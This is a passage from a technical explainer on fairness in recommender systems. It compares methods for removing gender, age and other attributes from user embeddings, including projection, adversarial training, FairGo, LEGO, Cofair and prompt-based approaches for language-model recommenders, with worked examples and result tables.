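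The guarantee holds only for the people whose embeddings went into the averages, and a few unusual users can distort those averages. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) points out this weakness but finds that projecting along the difference of averages works better in practice than the repeated method.

A nonlinear classifier can still predict gender. In the two-dimensional example, both women are at distance 5 from the centre and both men are at distance 1. A linear classifier has an AUC of 0.5, but a classifier that uses distance from the centre identifies everyone's gender correctly. NFCF's network has four hidden layers and can learn such patterns, which is one reason for adding the penalty.

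*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that word embeddings can still reveal gender associations after an earlier method has removed the gender direction. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 words with strong gender associations, such as names of stereotyped professions, guessed the association of 4,000 others with 89 per cent accuracy, compared with 98 per cent before the removal. The words mostly had the same neighbours as before, so "nurse" was still close to "receptionist" and "teacher". The removal method took its direction from pairs such as "he" and "she" rather than from the average difference between the words being tested, so it may have left linear traces as well. The equivalent figure for NFCF is unknown, because Islam and colleagues did not train a classifier to recover gender from the corrected embeddings.

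Even linear scoring can bring gender back when there are more than two careers to choose from. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, prove this with an example of four clusters. In a version with careers, suppose that two women have the embeddings (2, 2) and (−2, −2), and two men have (2, −2) and (−2, 2). Both groups average (0, 0), so there is nothing to subtract. Let the careers have these embeddings, with the inner product as the score:

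| Career | Embedding | Women's scores | Men's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing | (1, 1) | 4, −4 | 0, 0 |
| Teaching | (−1, −1) | −4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Engineering | (1, −1) | 0, 0 | 4, −4 |
| Programming | (−1, 1) | 0, 0 | −4, 4 |

The women's top recommendations are nursing and teaching, and the men's are engineering and programming, so the first item on a list always reveals the user's gender. NFCF's penalty would not correct this, because a sigmoid turns scores of 4, −4 and 0 into 0.98, 0.02 and 0.5, so every career averages 0.5 in both groups and $\epsilon_{mean}$ is zero. Real data is unlikely to be this symmetrical, but the example shows that neither correction guarantees similar lists. One of the team's simpler variants applies the projection and then predicts careers with logistic regression, a linear method. Its $\epsilon_{mean}$ was 0.229 on MovieLens and 0.407 on Facebook, both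 higher than for the pre-trained deep model with no correction.

Removing gender also conflicts with predicting an outcome linked to gender. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this for yes-or-no outcomes. Once the groups' overall averages are equal, either the embedding has lost all linear information about the outcome, or a linear classifier can still detect the attribute among people with the same outcome. In career recommendation, an embedding that still helps a linear model pick out computing students will therefore reveal gender among those students. The paper's alternative removes only the differences between groups that remain within each outcome. It kept more accuracy in tests on photographs of faces and chest X-rays, but it does not remove what the outcome itself reveals about the attribute.

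The projection also handles only one attribute with two values. Islam and colleagues see no obvious way to compute the direction for several attributes at once, and they suggest training against an adversary instead.

### Whether past careers are a fair target

All the hit rates above count a recommendation as correct if it matches the career the person already has. How good a test this is depends on why people have those careers. Islam and colleagues accept that women and men may partly want different things, but they also cite a US Department of Commerce report that attributes the gender gap in science and engineering partly to strong stereotypes and a lack of female role models.

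Suppose that a fifth of women and a fifth of men would enjoy computing and do well in it, but that half of those women were discouraged and went into other careers. If a recommender suggested computing to everyone in both groups who would suit it, checking its suggestions against career records would show it to be right about every man but wrong about half of the women. Training it on the same records would teach it to stop recommending computing to women like those who were discouraged. Anyone who believes that past careers largely reflect unequal opportunity therefore has reason to aim for recommendation independence and give less weight to a loss of accuracy. But full independence assumes that women and men would choose each career equally often if they had equal opportunities, and no existing data can confirm that.

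The opposing argument is that such a system is paternalistic. A woman who wants to be a nurse may find nursing further down her list because many women before her became nurses. The designer has then put their idea of a proper balance ahead of her wishes. On this view, a recommender should serve women's aims as accurately as men's, whatever those aims are. It should therefore aim for a small utility gap, but women and men need not get similar lists.

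This objection is strongest when people have said what they want, for instance by searching for nursing jobs. NFCF instead infers careers from films and Facebook pages, so it overrides nobody's stated interest if it doesn't count the Barbie page as evidence against computer science. The base model already treats people with the same likes in nearly the same way, since it is not given their gender. Anyone who wants to correct it must therefore believe that some likes should not count as evidence about careers because they mainly signal gender. That belief leads to the goal of a neutral representation. A perfectly neutral representation would also make the lists independent of gender, so someone who considers past careers legitimate would probably prefer the limited removal that He, Li and colleagues propose.

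In NFCF, one chooses between these positions by setting the penalty's target, $\epsilon_0$. A target of 0 pushes towards equal scores for women and men. *Neural Fair Collaborative Filtering* (Islam, Keya and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, notes that the target could instead be the value found in the data. The penalty would then apply only when the model exaggerates the existing differences. Using this target presumes that those differences are legitimate.

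Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested students' reactions to corrected recommendations in *When Biased Humans Meet Debiased AI*. They showed each of 202 students at a university in Maryland three recommended majors and asked whether they would consider them. Some students got recommendations from the variant with projection and logistic regression, and the others from a model trained only on people of their own gender. With 1 point for "yes" and half a point for "don't know", the corrected system averaged 0.279 and the single-gender model 0.372, a statistically significant difference.

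Men accounted for most of the reluctance. Their answers averaged 0.467 for majors they saw as male-dominated and 0.145 for those they saw as female-dominated, while women's answers differed little between the two. The study does not show how students would react to the full NFCF method, and its comparison system used gender more heavily than an ordinary recommender does. Both systems also predicted students' actual majors very poorly, with an NDCG@10 below 0.01 on a catalogue of 1,380 majors.

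Both sides can find support in these results. The students were less interested in the corrected recommendations, as people who consider the correction paternalistic would expect. But Wang and colleagues point out that even an unbiased person may avoid a field for fear of discrimination, so stated preferences, like past careers, can reflect unequal opportunity. They propose to "nudge" students into accepting more of the corrected recommendations. In a follow-up survey of 20 participants, the most popular nudges were explaining the system's approach to fairness and suggesting an unfamiliar subject as a minor rather than a change of major.

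## Training a recommender to hide a user's gender

Subtracting a gender direction from users' embeddings stops only linear classifiers from recovering gender, but adversarial training can in principle remove nonlinear traces too. While the recommender trains, a second network, the adversary, learns to predict each user's gender from the embedding, and the recommender learns to produce embeddings that make this prediction fail.

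In *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training*, Ganhör, Penz and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to a variational autoencoder and named the result Adv-MultVAE. They wanted to remove gender from the embeddings because a recommender that encodes it may widen the differences between women's and men's recommendations, and because anyone who obtains the embeddings could infer the gender of users who never chose to reveal it.

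### An autoencoder with an adversary attached

The base model, MultVAE, starts from a user's row of the interaction table, a long list $x$ of 0s and 1s. A neural network called the encoder turns this row into two short lists, $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and draws the embedding $z$ at random around $\mu$:

$$z = \mu + \sigma \odot \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, I).$$

Each number in $z$ is the corresponding number in $\mu$ plus some noise, and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. A second network, the decoder, expands $z$ into a probability $\pi_i$ for every item. The loss is

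$$L_{rec} = -\sum_i x_i \log \pi_i(z) + \beta\, KL\big(N(\mu,\sigma^2)\,\|\,N(0,I)\big).$$

The first term falls when the decoder gives more probability to the items that the user chose. The second term grows as the distribution of $z$ moves away from a standard normal distribution, which limits how much information $z$ can hold about any one user. The weight of the second term is $\beta$.

Adv-MultVAE adds the adversary $h$, a small network that takes $z$ as input and outputs the probability that the user is a woman. Its loss, $L_{adv}$, is low when it predicts gender well. The whole objective is

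$$\min_{\text{encoder, decoder}}\; \max_{h}\; \left( L_{rec} - L_{adv} \right).$$

The adversary can raise this expression only by lowering its own loss. The encoder can lower the expression by keeping information that helps the decoder and by making gender harder to predict.

Standard training software minimises a single loss, so the team used a gradient reversal layer, which Yaroslav Ganin and Victor Lempitsky had introduced in 2015. The layer sits between $z$ and the adversary. It passes $z$ on unchanged during the forward pass and multiplies the gradients by $-\lambda$ during the backward pass. The software can then minimise $L_{rec} + L_{adv}$, because the adversary receives the normal gradient of $L_{adv}$ and the encoder receives the reversed one. The operator can discard the adversary after training.

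### One step of training

Suppose a woman's embedding is $z$ = (0.5, 1) and the adversary's current weights are (2, 0). The adversary multiplies each number by its weight, adds the results and applies a sigmoid, which gives a probability of 0.73 that she is a woman. Its loss is therefore $-\ln 0.73 = 0.31$.

The gradient for the adversary's weights is the adversary's error, 0.73 − 1 = −0.27, times $z$, or (−0.13, −0.27). Training moves the weights against the gradient, so with a step size of 0.5 they become (2.07, 0.13). The adversary now relies slightly more on the first number in $z$ and begins to use the second.

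The gradient for $z$ is the same error times the old weights, or (−0.54, 0). Moving against this gradient would raise the first number in $z$ and make the woman's gender easier to predict. With $\lambda$ at 1, the reversal layer changes the gradient to (0.54, 0), so the encoder's weights change to lower the first number instead.

The decoder also sends back a gradient. Suppose the first number helps to predict this woman's films, and the gradient of $L_{rec}$ is (−0.7, 0.2). The two gradients add up to (−0.16, 0.2), so the first number still rises slightly. With $\lambda$ at 2, the sum is (0.38, 0.2) and the first number falls. The fairness weight $\lambda$ determines how useful a piece of gender-related information must be in recommending films for the model to keep it.

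### How much gender remained, and what it cost

Ganhör and colleagues tested the method on MovieLens 1M and on the Last.fm data collected by Melchiorre and colleagues, duplicating women's histories in the training set in the same way. They report the balanced accuracy of an attacker trained afterwards, which is the average of the share of women and the share of men it identifies correctly. Random guessing would score 0.5 on this measure, however unequal the groups are in size.

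| Data set and model | Attacker's balanced accuracy | NDCG@10 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, MultVAE at its best epoch | 0.707 | 0.621 | 0.596 |
| MovieLens, MultVAE at its last epoch | 0.693 | 0.591 | 0.566 |
| MovieLens, Adv-MultVAE | 0.572 | 0.593 | 0.569 |
| Last.fm, MultVAE at its best epoch | 0.717 | 0.211 | 0.192 |
| Last.fm, MultVAE at its last epoch | 0.717 | 0.206 | 0.189 |
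| Last.fm, Adv-MultVAE | 0.609 | 0.206 | 0.189 |

Adversarial training removed about two thirds of the attacker's advantage over chance on MovieLens and half on Last.fm. Women make up 28 per cent of MovieLens users. If the attacker is equally accurate for women and men, 48 per cent of the MovieLens users it labels as women would be women with MultVAE, and 34 per cent with Adv-MultVAE.

NDCG fell by 4.5 per cent on MovieLens and 2.4 per cent on Last.fm, and both losses were statistically significant. Much of this may come from how the team chose when to stop training. For MultVAE, they kept the epoch, or pass through the training data, with the highest NDCG on the validation users. This epoch came early, because the model then began to overfit and its accuracy slowly declined. For Adv-MultVAE, they kept the epoch at which the adversary did worst, which was usually near the end of training.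 When they compared Adv-MultVAE with MultVAE at its last epoch instead, NDCG and recall did not differ significantly, so the longer training, rather than the adversary, seems to account for the loss. Longer training does not hide gender by itself, since the attacker did almost as well on MultVAE's last epoch as on its best one.

A company would still have to accept less accurate recommendations. The adversary's accuracy fell considerably only in the later epochs, when NDCG had already declined, so stopping early would have left more information about gender in the embeddings. Ganhör and colleagues suggest choosing the epoch by both measures together, which might recover some recommendation accuracy but leak more information about gender.

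### Why a new attacker beats the adversary

The adversary's accuracy understates how much gender information remains in the embeddings. The new attacker did better than the adversary at every value of $\lambda$ that Ganhör and colleagues tried. On MovieLens, the adversary's accuracy fell close to chance, but the attacker's did not.

Each step trains the encoder only against the adversary's current weights. In the example above, the adversary relied on the first number, so training flattened that number. The second number may still reveal gender, but the adversary needs many steps to learn to use it, and by then the encoder may have shifted the information elsewhere. The adversary can therefore stay near chance throughout training, even though a classifier with enough time could recover gender from the embeddings at any point. A new attacker has that time because the embeddings it trains on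 no longer change. A failing adversary also trains the encoder poorly. If its weights are close to zero, so is the gradient it sends back, and training removes little more of the gender information.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, had already found the same problem in classifiers for tweets. One of their networks predicted whether a tweet was positive or negative while an adversary tried to predict the writer's race. After 50 epochs the adversary was right 49.0 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing, since the data were balanced. A new attacker with the same architecture, trained and tested on the same data, reached 56.0 per cent, and 59.7 per cent on tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training. In another task, the attacker's accuracy for gender fell only from 60.1 to 58.5 per cent, even though the adversary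 was again near chance.

Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, higher values of $\lambda$, and several adversaries with different starting weights. Each helped to some extent, but none removed all the demographic information, and with $\lambda$ above 5 the network could no longer learn its main task. They advise against relying on adversarial training to make a representation neutral.

### Filtering finished embeddings

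*Learning Fair Representations for Recommendation* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2021) introduces FairGo, which works on the embeddings of any trained recommender, whereas Adv-MultVAE requires training the whole recommender with an adversary. FairGo passes each embedding through a filter, a small neural network that outputs a new embedding. It trains the filter to keep predicted ratings accurate while preventing an adversary from predicting gender from the filtered user embeddings.

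FairGo filters the items too, because the films that people watch also reveal their gender. With a graph network on MovieLens 1M, a classifier reached an AUC of 0.704 from users' own embeddings and 0.680 from the average embedding of the films that each user had rated. A user's more distant neighbours in the graph revealed less. At the second step, which leads to people who rated the same films, the AUC was 0.581, and at the third it was 0.513. FairGo therefore also trains the filter against predictions from

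$$\bar{q}_u = \frac{\sum_i x_{ui}\, q'_i}{\sum_i x_{ui}},$$

where $q'_i$ is the filtered embedding of film $i$ and $x_{ui}$ is the user's rating of it.

On MovieLens, the AUC for gender fell from 0.704 to 0.504, while the typical error of a predicted rating rose by 6 per cent, from 0.856 to 0.907 stars. On Last.fm-360K, where there was less gender information to remove, the AUC fell from 0.570 to 0.535 and the error rose from 0.703 to 0.707.

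The attacker's AUC of 0.504 is close to chance, but the attacker was a linear classifier. The filter had trained against a stronger adversary, a network with several layers. A nonlinear attacker, like the one Ganhör and colleagues used, might have recovered more information about gender.

Wu and colleagues also tested a penalty on non-parity, the difference between women's and men's average predicted ratings. On MovieLens, gender could then be recovered with an AUC of 0.843, higher than for either recommender without a penalty. Making predictions more equal on average can therefore make gender easier to recover, probably because a model must represent which users are women to shift all their predictions together.

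### Hidden gender and unequal accuracy

The main objection to this line of work is that low attacker accuracy does not directly measure the utility gap. Ganhör and colleagues judge their method by the attacker's accuracy and the recommender's overall accuracy. They do not report NDCG separately for women and men, and they leave to future work which users the method affects.

Hiding gender does help with recommendation independence, and a perfectly neutral representation guarantees it. *Post-Training Fairness Control* (Chen, Chen and Zhao, 2026) proves a version of this for average scores, but the proof requires the best possible adversary, and the adversaries in actual training fall short of that.

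Hiding gender does not guarantee equal accuracy for men and women, because accuracy also depends on what each user goes on to choose. A recommender that gave every user the same embedding would hide gender perfectly, but it would recommend the same list to everyone, and that list could suit men far better than women.

*FairDgcl* (2024) offers a proof that raising the adversary's loss limits the utility gap. But at the key step, the proof replaces the difference in the adversary's predictions for the two groups with the difference in recommendation quality, without deriving one from the other. The paper's experiments are more informative because they measure the gap between women and men for several methods, including FairGo, with LightGCN as the base model.

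| Data set | LightGCN: NDCG@10 and gap | FairGo: NDCG@10 and gap | FairDgcl: NDCG@10 and gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | 0.195, 0.0315 | 0.196, 0.0325 | 0.213, 0.0176 |
| MovieLens 100K | 0.265, 0.0102 | 0.270, 0.0050 | 0.274, 0.0043 |
| Last.fm | 0.073, 0.0085 | 0.072, 0.0070 | 0.105, 0.0058 |
| Tmall shopping data | 0.068, 0.0006 | 0.067, 0.0008 | 0.071, 0.0007 |

FairGo left the gap on MovieLens 1M practically unchanged for lists of ten films and narrowed it slightly for lists of 20 or 30. On Last.fm, it cut the gap by 18 per cent for lists of ten and by about a third for longer lists. The halving of the gap on MovieLens 100K is based on only 943 users. These experiments did not test how well an attacker could infer users' gender from the filtered embeddings.

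FairDgcl is an adversarial method, and it narrowed the gap on MovieLens 1M by 44 per cent. If men were the better-served group, as they usually are on MovieLens, women's NDCG rose from about 0.172 to 0.200 and men's from 0.203 to 0.218. Hiding gender may not be the cause of these gains. The method also trains two networks to produce altered versions of the interaction graph and pulls each user's embeddings from the two versions closer together. This could improve recommendations for people with little data, whatever their gender.

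Chen, Chen and Zhao had earlier measured both leakage and group differences in outcomes. *Investigating User-Side Fairness in Outcome and Process for Multi-Type Sensitive Attributes* (2025) compares adversarial learning with a penalty on group differences, on four data sets and for attributes that include gender, age, activity and personality. It concludes that adversarial learning has the greater potential to balance hiding the attribute with equalizing outcomes. This suggests that hiding an attribute need not make outcomes less equal, though a utility gap can remain even when adversarial learning balances the two goals better than a penalty does.

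Pay may be a more telling outcome for job recommendations. *Closing the Gender Wage Gap* (Rus, Luppes and colleagues, 2022) used adversarial training to remove gender from embeddings of the words in 12 million job advertisements and 900,000 CVs. Without this training, the system recommended jobs with significantly lower salaries to women than to men. The training eliminated that difference. This is evidence that removing gender can change which jobs people are recommended. However, equal average salaries do not show that the jobs suit women and men equally well, and they can result from recommending lower-paid jobs to men.

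The objection is therefore strongest when the aim is equal accuracy. If the aim is instead recommendation independence, low leakage is closer to the real goal, provided that it was measured with a strong enough attacker.

### Removing age as well as gender

Embeddings contain information about more than gender, and removing one attribute may leave the others in place. *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders* (Escobedo, Ganhör and colleagues, 2024) extends Adv-MultVAE to several attributes. The extended model, AdvXMultVAE, has a separate adversary and $\lambda$ for each attribute and adds up the adversaries' losses. The age adversary predicts a number instead of a category, and its loss is the squared error.

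The table gives their results on MovieLens 1M, with the attacker's error for age converted to years. The conversion assumes that the published figures are percentages of the 60-year range to which the team scaled users' ages. A larger error means the embeddings reveal less about age.

| Model | NDCG@10 | Attacker's balanced accuracy for gender | Attacker's error for age |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultVAE | 0.627 | 0.698 | 8.7 years |
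| Adversary for gender only | 0.612 | 0.591 | 8.7 years |
| Adversary for age only | 0.625 | 0.693 | 10.3 years |
| Both, settings that best hide gender | 0.612 | 0.571 | 10.1 years |
| Both, settings that best hide age | 0.611 | 0.590 | 10.3 years |

Removing gender did nothing to hide age, and removing age did almost nothing to hide gender. Removing both reduced accuracy no more than removing gender alone. The joint model also seems to hide gender slightly better than the single adversary, but the difference of 0.02 is small compared with the standard deviation of nearly 0.06 across the five test groups.

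On a Last.fm sample of 8,663 users, the attacker's balanced accuracy for gender fell from 0.670 to 0.528 with both adversaries, and NDCG fell from 0.475 to 0.459. The error for age rose only from 5.1 to 5.3 years. Escobedo and colleagues suggest that listeners' tastes in this sample may be only weakly related to the ages they state.

### Unlearning attributes after training

A service that later has to protect another attribute must retrain AdvXMultVAE. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *LEGO* by changing only the user embeddings, after training is finished. They call the task attribute unlearning, since the model has to "forget" an attribute that was never explicitly in its training data.

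LEGO first makes a separate copy of the embeddings for each attribute and removes that attribute from the copy. It does so by reducing the mutual information between embedding and attribute, which is zero when the embedding is of no help in predicting the attribute. The exact value is hard to compute, so a classifier $q$ provides an estimate from a batch of $B$ users:

$$\hat{I} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{u} \Big[ \log q(s_u \mid p_u) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{v} \log q(s_v \mid p_u) \Big].$$

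The first term is high when the classifier gives a high probability to the user's true group $s_u$. The second is the average log-probability that the same prediction gives to the groups of all users in the batch. Suppose half the users are women and the classifier always gives the true gender a probability of 0.8. The estimate is then $\ln 0.8 - \tfrac{1}{2}(\ln 0.8 + \ln 0.2) = 0.69$. If it always gives 0.5, the estimate is 0. Training alternates between improving the classifier and moving the embeddings to lower the estimate, so LEGO still depends on an adversary trained alongside the embeddings. If the embeddings move further than a set distance from their original values, the method pulls them back, which protects accuracy.

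In the second step, LEGO takes a weighted average of the copies and adjusts only those weights. To protect a new attribute, the service makes one more copy and finds new weights.

The table shows the results for gender on MovieLens 1M. NDCG is far lower than in the previous experiments because each user has only one hidden film and the model ranks it against the whole catalogue. With a single attribute, AdvXMultVAE amounts to Adv-MultVAE. Yu and colleagues adapted its adversary to the other two base models.

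| Base model | Original: balanced accuracy, NDCG@10 | Adversarial training | LEGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural collaborative filtering | 0.761, 0.041 | 0.552, 0.043 | 0.475, 0.040 |
| LightGCN | 0.713, 0.046 | 0.642, 0.022 | 0.512, 0.045 |
| MultVAE | 0.721, 0.044 | 0.637, 0.024 | 0.532, 0.044 |

LEGO reduced a nonlinear attacker's ability to predict gender to near chance, with little or no loss of recommendation accuracy. The poor results for adversarial training are harder to interpret. It nearly halved MultVAE's NDCG, whereas NDCG fell by only about 2 per cent in the original experiment by Escobedo and colleagues. Yu and colleagues trained MultVAE for 20 epochs instead of 200. If they also trained the adversarial version for only 20, they may have stopped too early, because leakage in the original experiment fell mainly in the later epochs.

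LEGO works less well when it has to hide several attributes. The copy without age still contains gender information, so averaging it with the copy without gender brings back some of that information. With LightGCN, the attacker's balanced accuracy for gender was 0.512 when LEGO removed gender alone and 0.551 when it removed gender and occupation together. When Yu and colleagues removed gender, age and occupation from MultVAE, the attackers' balanced accuracy averaged 0.396, down from 0.494. Chance averages about 0.294 for these three attributes, which have two, three and 21 categories, so about half of the attackers' advantage over chance remained.

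The method also needs the attribute label of every user whose embedding it corrects, because it uses that label to move the embedding directly. The encoder in Adv-MultVAE, by contrast, can process the history of a user who never stated a gender.

### Choosing the level of fairness after training

All these methods set the strength of the correction before or during training, so a company that wants to compare five strengths has to train the recommender five times. Chen, Chen and Zhao's 2026 method, Cofair, trains it once and lets the operator choose among five strengths afterwards.

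Cofair passes each user embedding through a layer shared by all levels and through a small network, an adapter, specific to each level, then combines the two outputs into a separate embedding for each level. The adversary has more weight at higher levels, and training sets these weights automatically. A further penalty applies whenever a user's gender is easier to predict at one level than at the level below. This penalty discourages such cases but does not rule them out, because training can accept some in return for accuracy. The team nevertheless presents it as a guarantee that no user's result gets worse.

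To measure fairness, Chen, Chen and Zhao compare how the recommended items are distributed between women and men. They label the result "DP", and it is a measure of recommendation independence, with 0 as the ideal. One set of tests gave these results:

| Level | NDCG@10 | Difference in recommended items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2015 | 0.2707 |
| 2 | 0.1996 | 0.2508 |
| 3 | 0.1980 | 0.2329 |
| 4 | 0.1987 | 0.2017 |
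| 5 | 0.1913 | 0.1891 |

From the first level to the last, the difference between the groups fell by 30 per cent and NDCG fell by 5 per cent. Level 4 was better than level 3 on both measures and achieved most of the reduction in the difference while lowering NDCG by only 1.4 per cent. The step to the last level lowered NDCG more than all the earlier steps combined.

The team compared Cofair with four earlier methods, including FairGo, on MovieLens and Last.fm with two base models. Cofair offered the best trade-off in 15 of 16 comparisons and was usually faster to train. Multiplying the published time per epoch by the number of epochs gives Cofair a training time of 36 seconds on MovieLens with matrix factorization, compared with 135 for the fastest alternative and 1,105 for FairGo. With LightGCN on Last.fm, though, one alternative took 623 seconds and Cofair took 989.

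The experiments did not use a new attacker or measure the utility gap. An operator who moves from level 1 to level 5 can therefore see how much closer women's and men's lists become, but would need further tests to learn how much the embeddings still reveal about gender and whether women's recommendations have become more accurate.

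## Removing demographic information from language-model recommenders

Most of the methods so far correct a single embedding per user. A language model that recommends from text usually has no such embedding. Rampisela gives an example prompt that assigns the model the role of film recommender and lists in order what a user watched and liked, from *American Beauty* and *Magnolia* to *Fight Club*. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector. It passes the vectors through many layers that mix information between them, so information about the user is spread across all the vectors. It then writes the recommended titles one token at a time.

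The prompt may state a user's gender, or the model may infer it from the films and other clues. The survey *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists names, occupations and writing style among these clues.

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore demographic clues. Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026), in *Can Fairness Be Prompted?*, tried this on news and job recommendations, using prompts that implied the user's gender only through pronouns or social roles. In some cases the instruction made the model overcompensate for the gender it had inferred. Such instructions don't change the model's parameters, and Ma and colleagues consider them brittle because their effect depends on the wording and the model.

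### Counterfactual fairness

The usual goal for these systems is counterfactual fairness, which asks whether a person would have received the same recommendations if that person's gender had been different. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Personalized Counterfactual Fairness in Recommendation*, define it by

$$P\big(R_u^{A} = r \mid x_u,\, s_u = A\big) = P\big(R_u^{B} = r \mid x_u,\, s_u = A\big) \quad \text{for every list } r.$$

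Here $s_u$ is user $u$'s group, $R_u^{A}$ is the list the user receives as a member of group $A$, and $R_u^{B}$ is the list the same user would have received as a member of any other group $B$. The variable $x_u$ is everything about the user that does not causally depend on the attribute.

Replacing "male" with "female" in the prompt and comparing the two lists, as Goksu's team did when they balanced fine-tuning data, tests only part of the definition. Viewing history is not part of $x_u$, because gender can influence what people watch. If Ana had been a man, she might have seen different films, and the prompt would have listed those, but swapping one word leaves her history unchanged. A model that ignores the word but infers gender from the films would therefore pass the test, as would any model whose prompts never mention gender.

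Nobody can observe which films a female user would have watched as a man, so Li and colleagues aim for a user embedding that contains no information about gender. Removing this information is sufficient for counterfactual fairness if the recommendations depend on the user only through the embedding. It is not necessary, since a model can encode gender without using it to choose recommendations.

The definition is disputed even as an ideal. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness for Recommender Systems* (2023) objects to removing every effect of a sensitive attribute and proposes removing only the unfair ones. For example, one might accept recommendations that reflect gender's influence on someone's taste in films, but not its influence on which vacancies a careers site used to show them. Separating fair from unfair effects requires a causal model of how the data arose, and people may disagree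 about which effects are unfair.

### Letting users choose what to hide

Li and colleagues let each user decide which attributes the recommender should ignore. One person may object to recommendations based on age but not mind those based on gender. Their system passes the user's embedding through a filter trained against an adversary, much as FairGo does.

Li and colleagues tried two designs. The separate method trains a filter for every combination of attributes, which takes seven filters for three attributes but 1,023 for ten. The combination method trains one filter per attribute and averages the outputs of the filters for the attributes the user has chosen. Averaging can restore gender information that the filters removed, as it did in LEGO. Li and colleagues counter this by training the adversaries on the averaged output, choosing attributes at random for each batch.

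On MovieLens 1M with matrix factorization, an attacker's AUC for gender fell from 0.787 to 0.535 with the separate method and 0.552 with the combination method. NDCG@5 fell from 0.496 to 0.478 and 0.465, respectively. With a deep version of matrix factorization, the attacker's AUC was lower with the combination method (0.500) than with the separate method (0.607). The attackers had the same architecture as the adversaries, so a different kind of attacker might have predicted gender better.

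### Learned prompts for a frozen model

These filters need a user embedding to work on, and retraining a language model for each attribute would take a lot of computation. *UP5* (Hua, Ge and colleagues, 2023) instead leaves the model unchanged and adds a learned prompt for each attribute. Each prompt is 5 to 30 vectors placed before the user's text. The vectors don't correspond to actual words, and training can set them to any values.

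The base model, P5, has about 110 million parameters and identifies users and films by number. When Hua and colleagues asked it directly for a user's gender, its answers were no better than guessing. But a classifier trained on the vectors for the user's tokens predicted gender with an AUC of 0.747, so questioning a model can miss information that it encodes.

To hide gender, a learned prompt is trained to keep recommendations accurate while making a classifier that predicts gender fail. Another learned prompt helps the part of the model that writes the answer. The shortest prompts add 0.08 per cent to the model's number of parameters. If a user wants to hide several attributes, a network called the Prompt Mixture combines the prompts for those attributes, so each combination doesn't need its own trained prompt.

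Hua and colleagues tested two tasks. In direct recommendation, the prompt gives a user number and about 100 candidate films but no history. In sequential recommendation, it gives the films the user has watched. Hiding gender lowered the classifier's AUC to 0.542. It also lowered the percentage of users for whom the model's first choice was the right film (Hit@1), from 20.6 to 16.4 per cent in the direct task and from 30.3 to 26.8 per cent in the sequential one.

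### Kernel projection step by step

UP5 still relies on adversarial training, which can be unstable. *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters* (Cui, Wang and Ning, 2026) replaces the adversary with a directly calculated projection. The base model is a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 with small trainable additions for recommendation.

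The method starts from a vector $h$ that summarises the whole prompt. It adds a little random noise to $h$ and then computes 4,096 extra features,

$$\varphi(h) = \sqrt{2/D}\,\cos(\Omega h + b), \qquad D = 4096,$$

where $\Omega$ and $b$ contain random numbers. Each feature is a wave running across the space of possible vectors in a random direction. A weighted sum of enough waves can approximate a curved boundary, so a linear classifier that uses them can find patterns that a weighted sum of the original numbers would miss. One such pattern is the earlier example in which women's embeddings lay far from the centre and men's near it. The method is called a kernel projection because the inner product of two users' features approximates a Gaussian kernel, a standard measure of similarity.

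Next, the method joins $h$ and $\varphi(h)$ together and applies the repeated projection from *Null It Out*, removing the directions that successive linear classifiers use to predict gender until leakage falls below a threshold. If the rows of $W$ are the directions found, the matrix that removes them all is

$$\hat{P} = I - W^\top (W W^\top)^{-1} W.$$

The language model can't accommodate the 4,096 extra features, so Cui and colleagues multiply $h$ by only the upper-left block of $\hat{P}$, which maps the original numbers to new ones. After each round of training, they measure leakage again and recalculate the projection if necessary. They needed at most three updates.

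Cutting out the block weakens the correction. Suppose $h$ is a single number, there is one extra feature, and the classifier finds one direction of length 1. The block is then a single number, 1 minus the square of the direction's first entry.

| Direction that predicts gender | What the classifier relies on | Share of $h$ that remains |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Only the original number | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | Both | 0.64 |
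| (0, 1) | Only the extra feature | 1 |

The method deletes the signal in the first row but only shrinks it in the second, where a new classifier can undo the shrinkage by using larger weights. In the last row, the extra feature reveals a curved gender signal, but the method leaves $h$ unchanged. Cui and colleagues' proof doesn't establish their claim that the block is itself a projection, which would delete some directions completely and leave the rest alone. If $A$ is the block and $B$ the part of $\hat{P}$ beside it, then $A^2 = A - BB^\top$, whereas a projection requires $A^2 = A$.

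Measured leakage nevertheless fell steeply, perhaps because the classifiers relied mostly on the original numbers, later training changed the vectors, or the test missed some of what remained. Even a complete kernel projection offers limited protection. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) found that it hid gender from classifiers using the same kernel, but other nonlinear classifiers could still recover it. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) describes the same weakness in existing erasure methods generally. Its method removes nonlinear traces gradually, which shows how much usefulness is lost as they are removed.

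### The gated adapter step by step

Fully applying separate projections for gender, age and occupation could delete much of the information the model needs. Cui and colleagues therefore add an adapter, a small trainable module, after each of the model's attention blocks, which mix information between tokens. The adapter first sets the strength of each projection and is then meant to restore useful information that the projections removed.

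The strengths come from a gate, which reads a summary of the prompt and gives each of the $K$ attributes a weight $\alpha_k$. The weights are positive and add up to 1. With $P_k$ as the block for attribute $k$, the corrected vector is

$$h^* = h - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k\,(h - P_k h).$$

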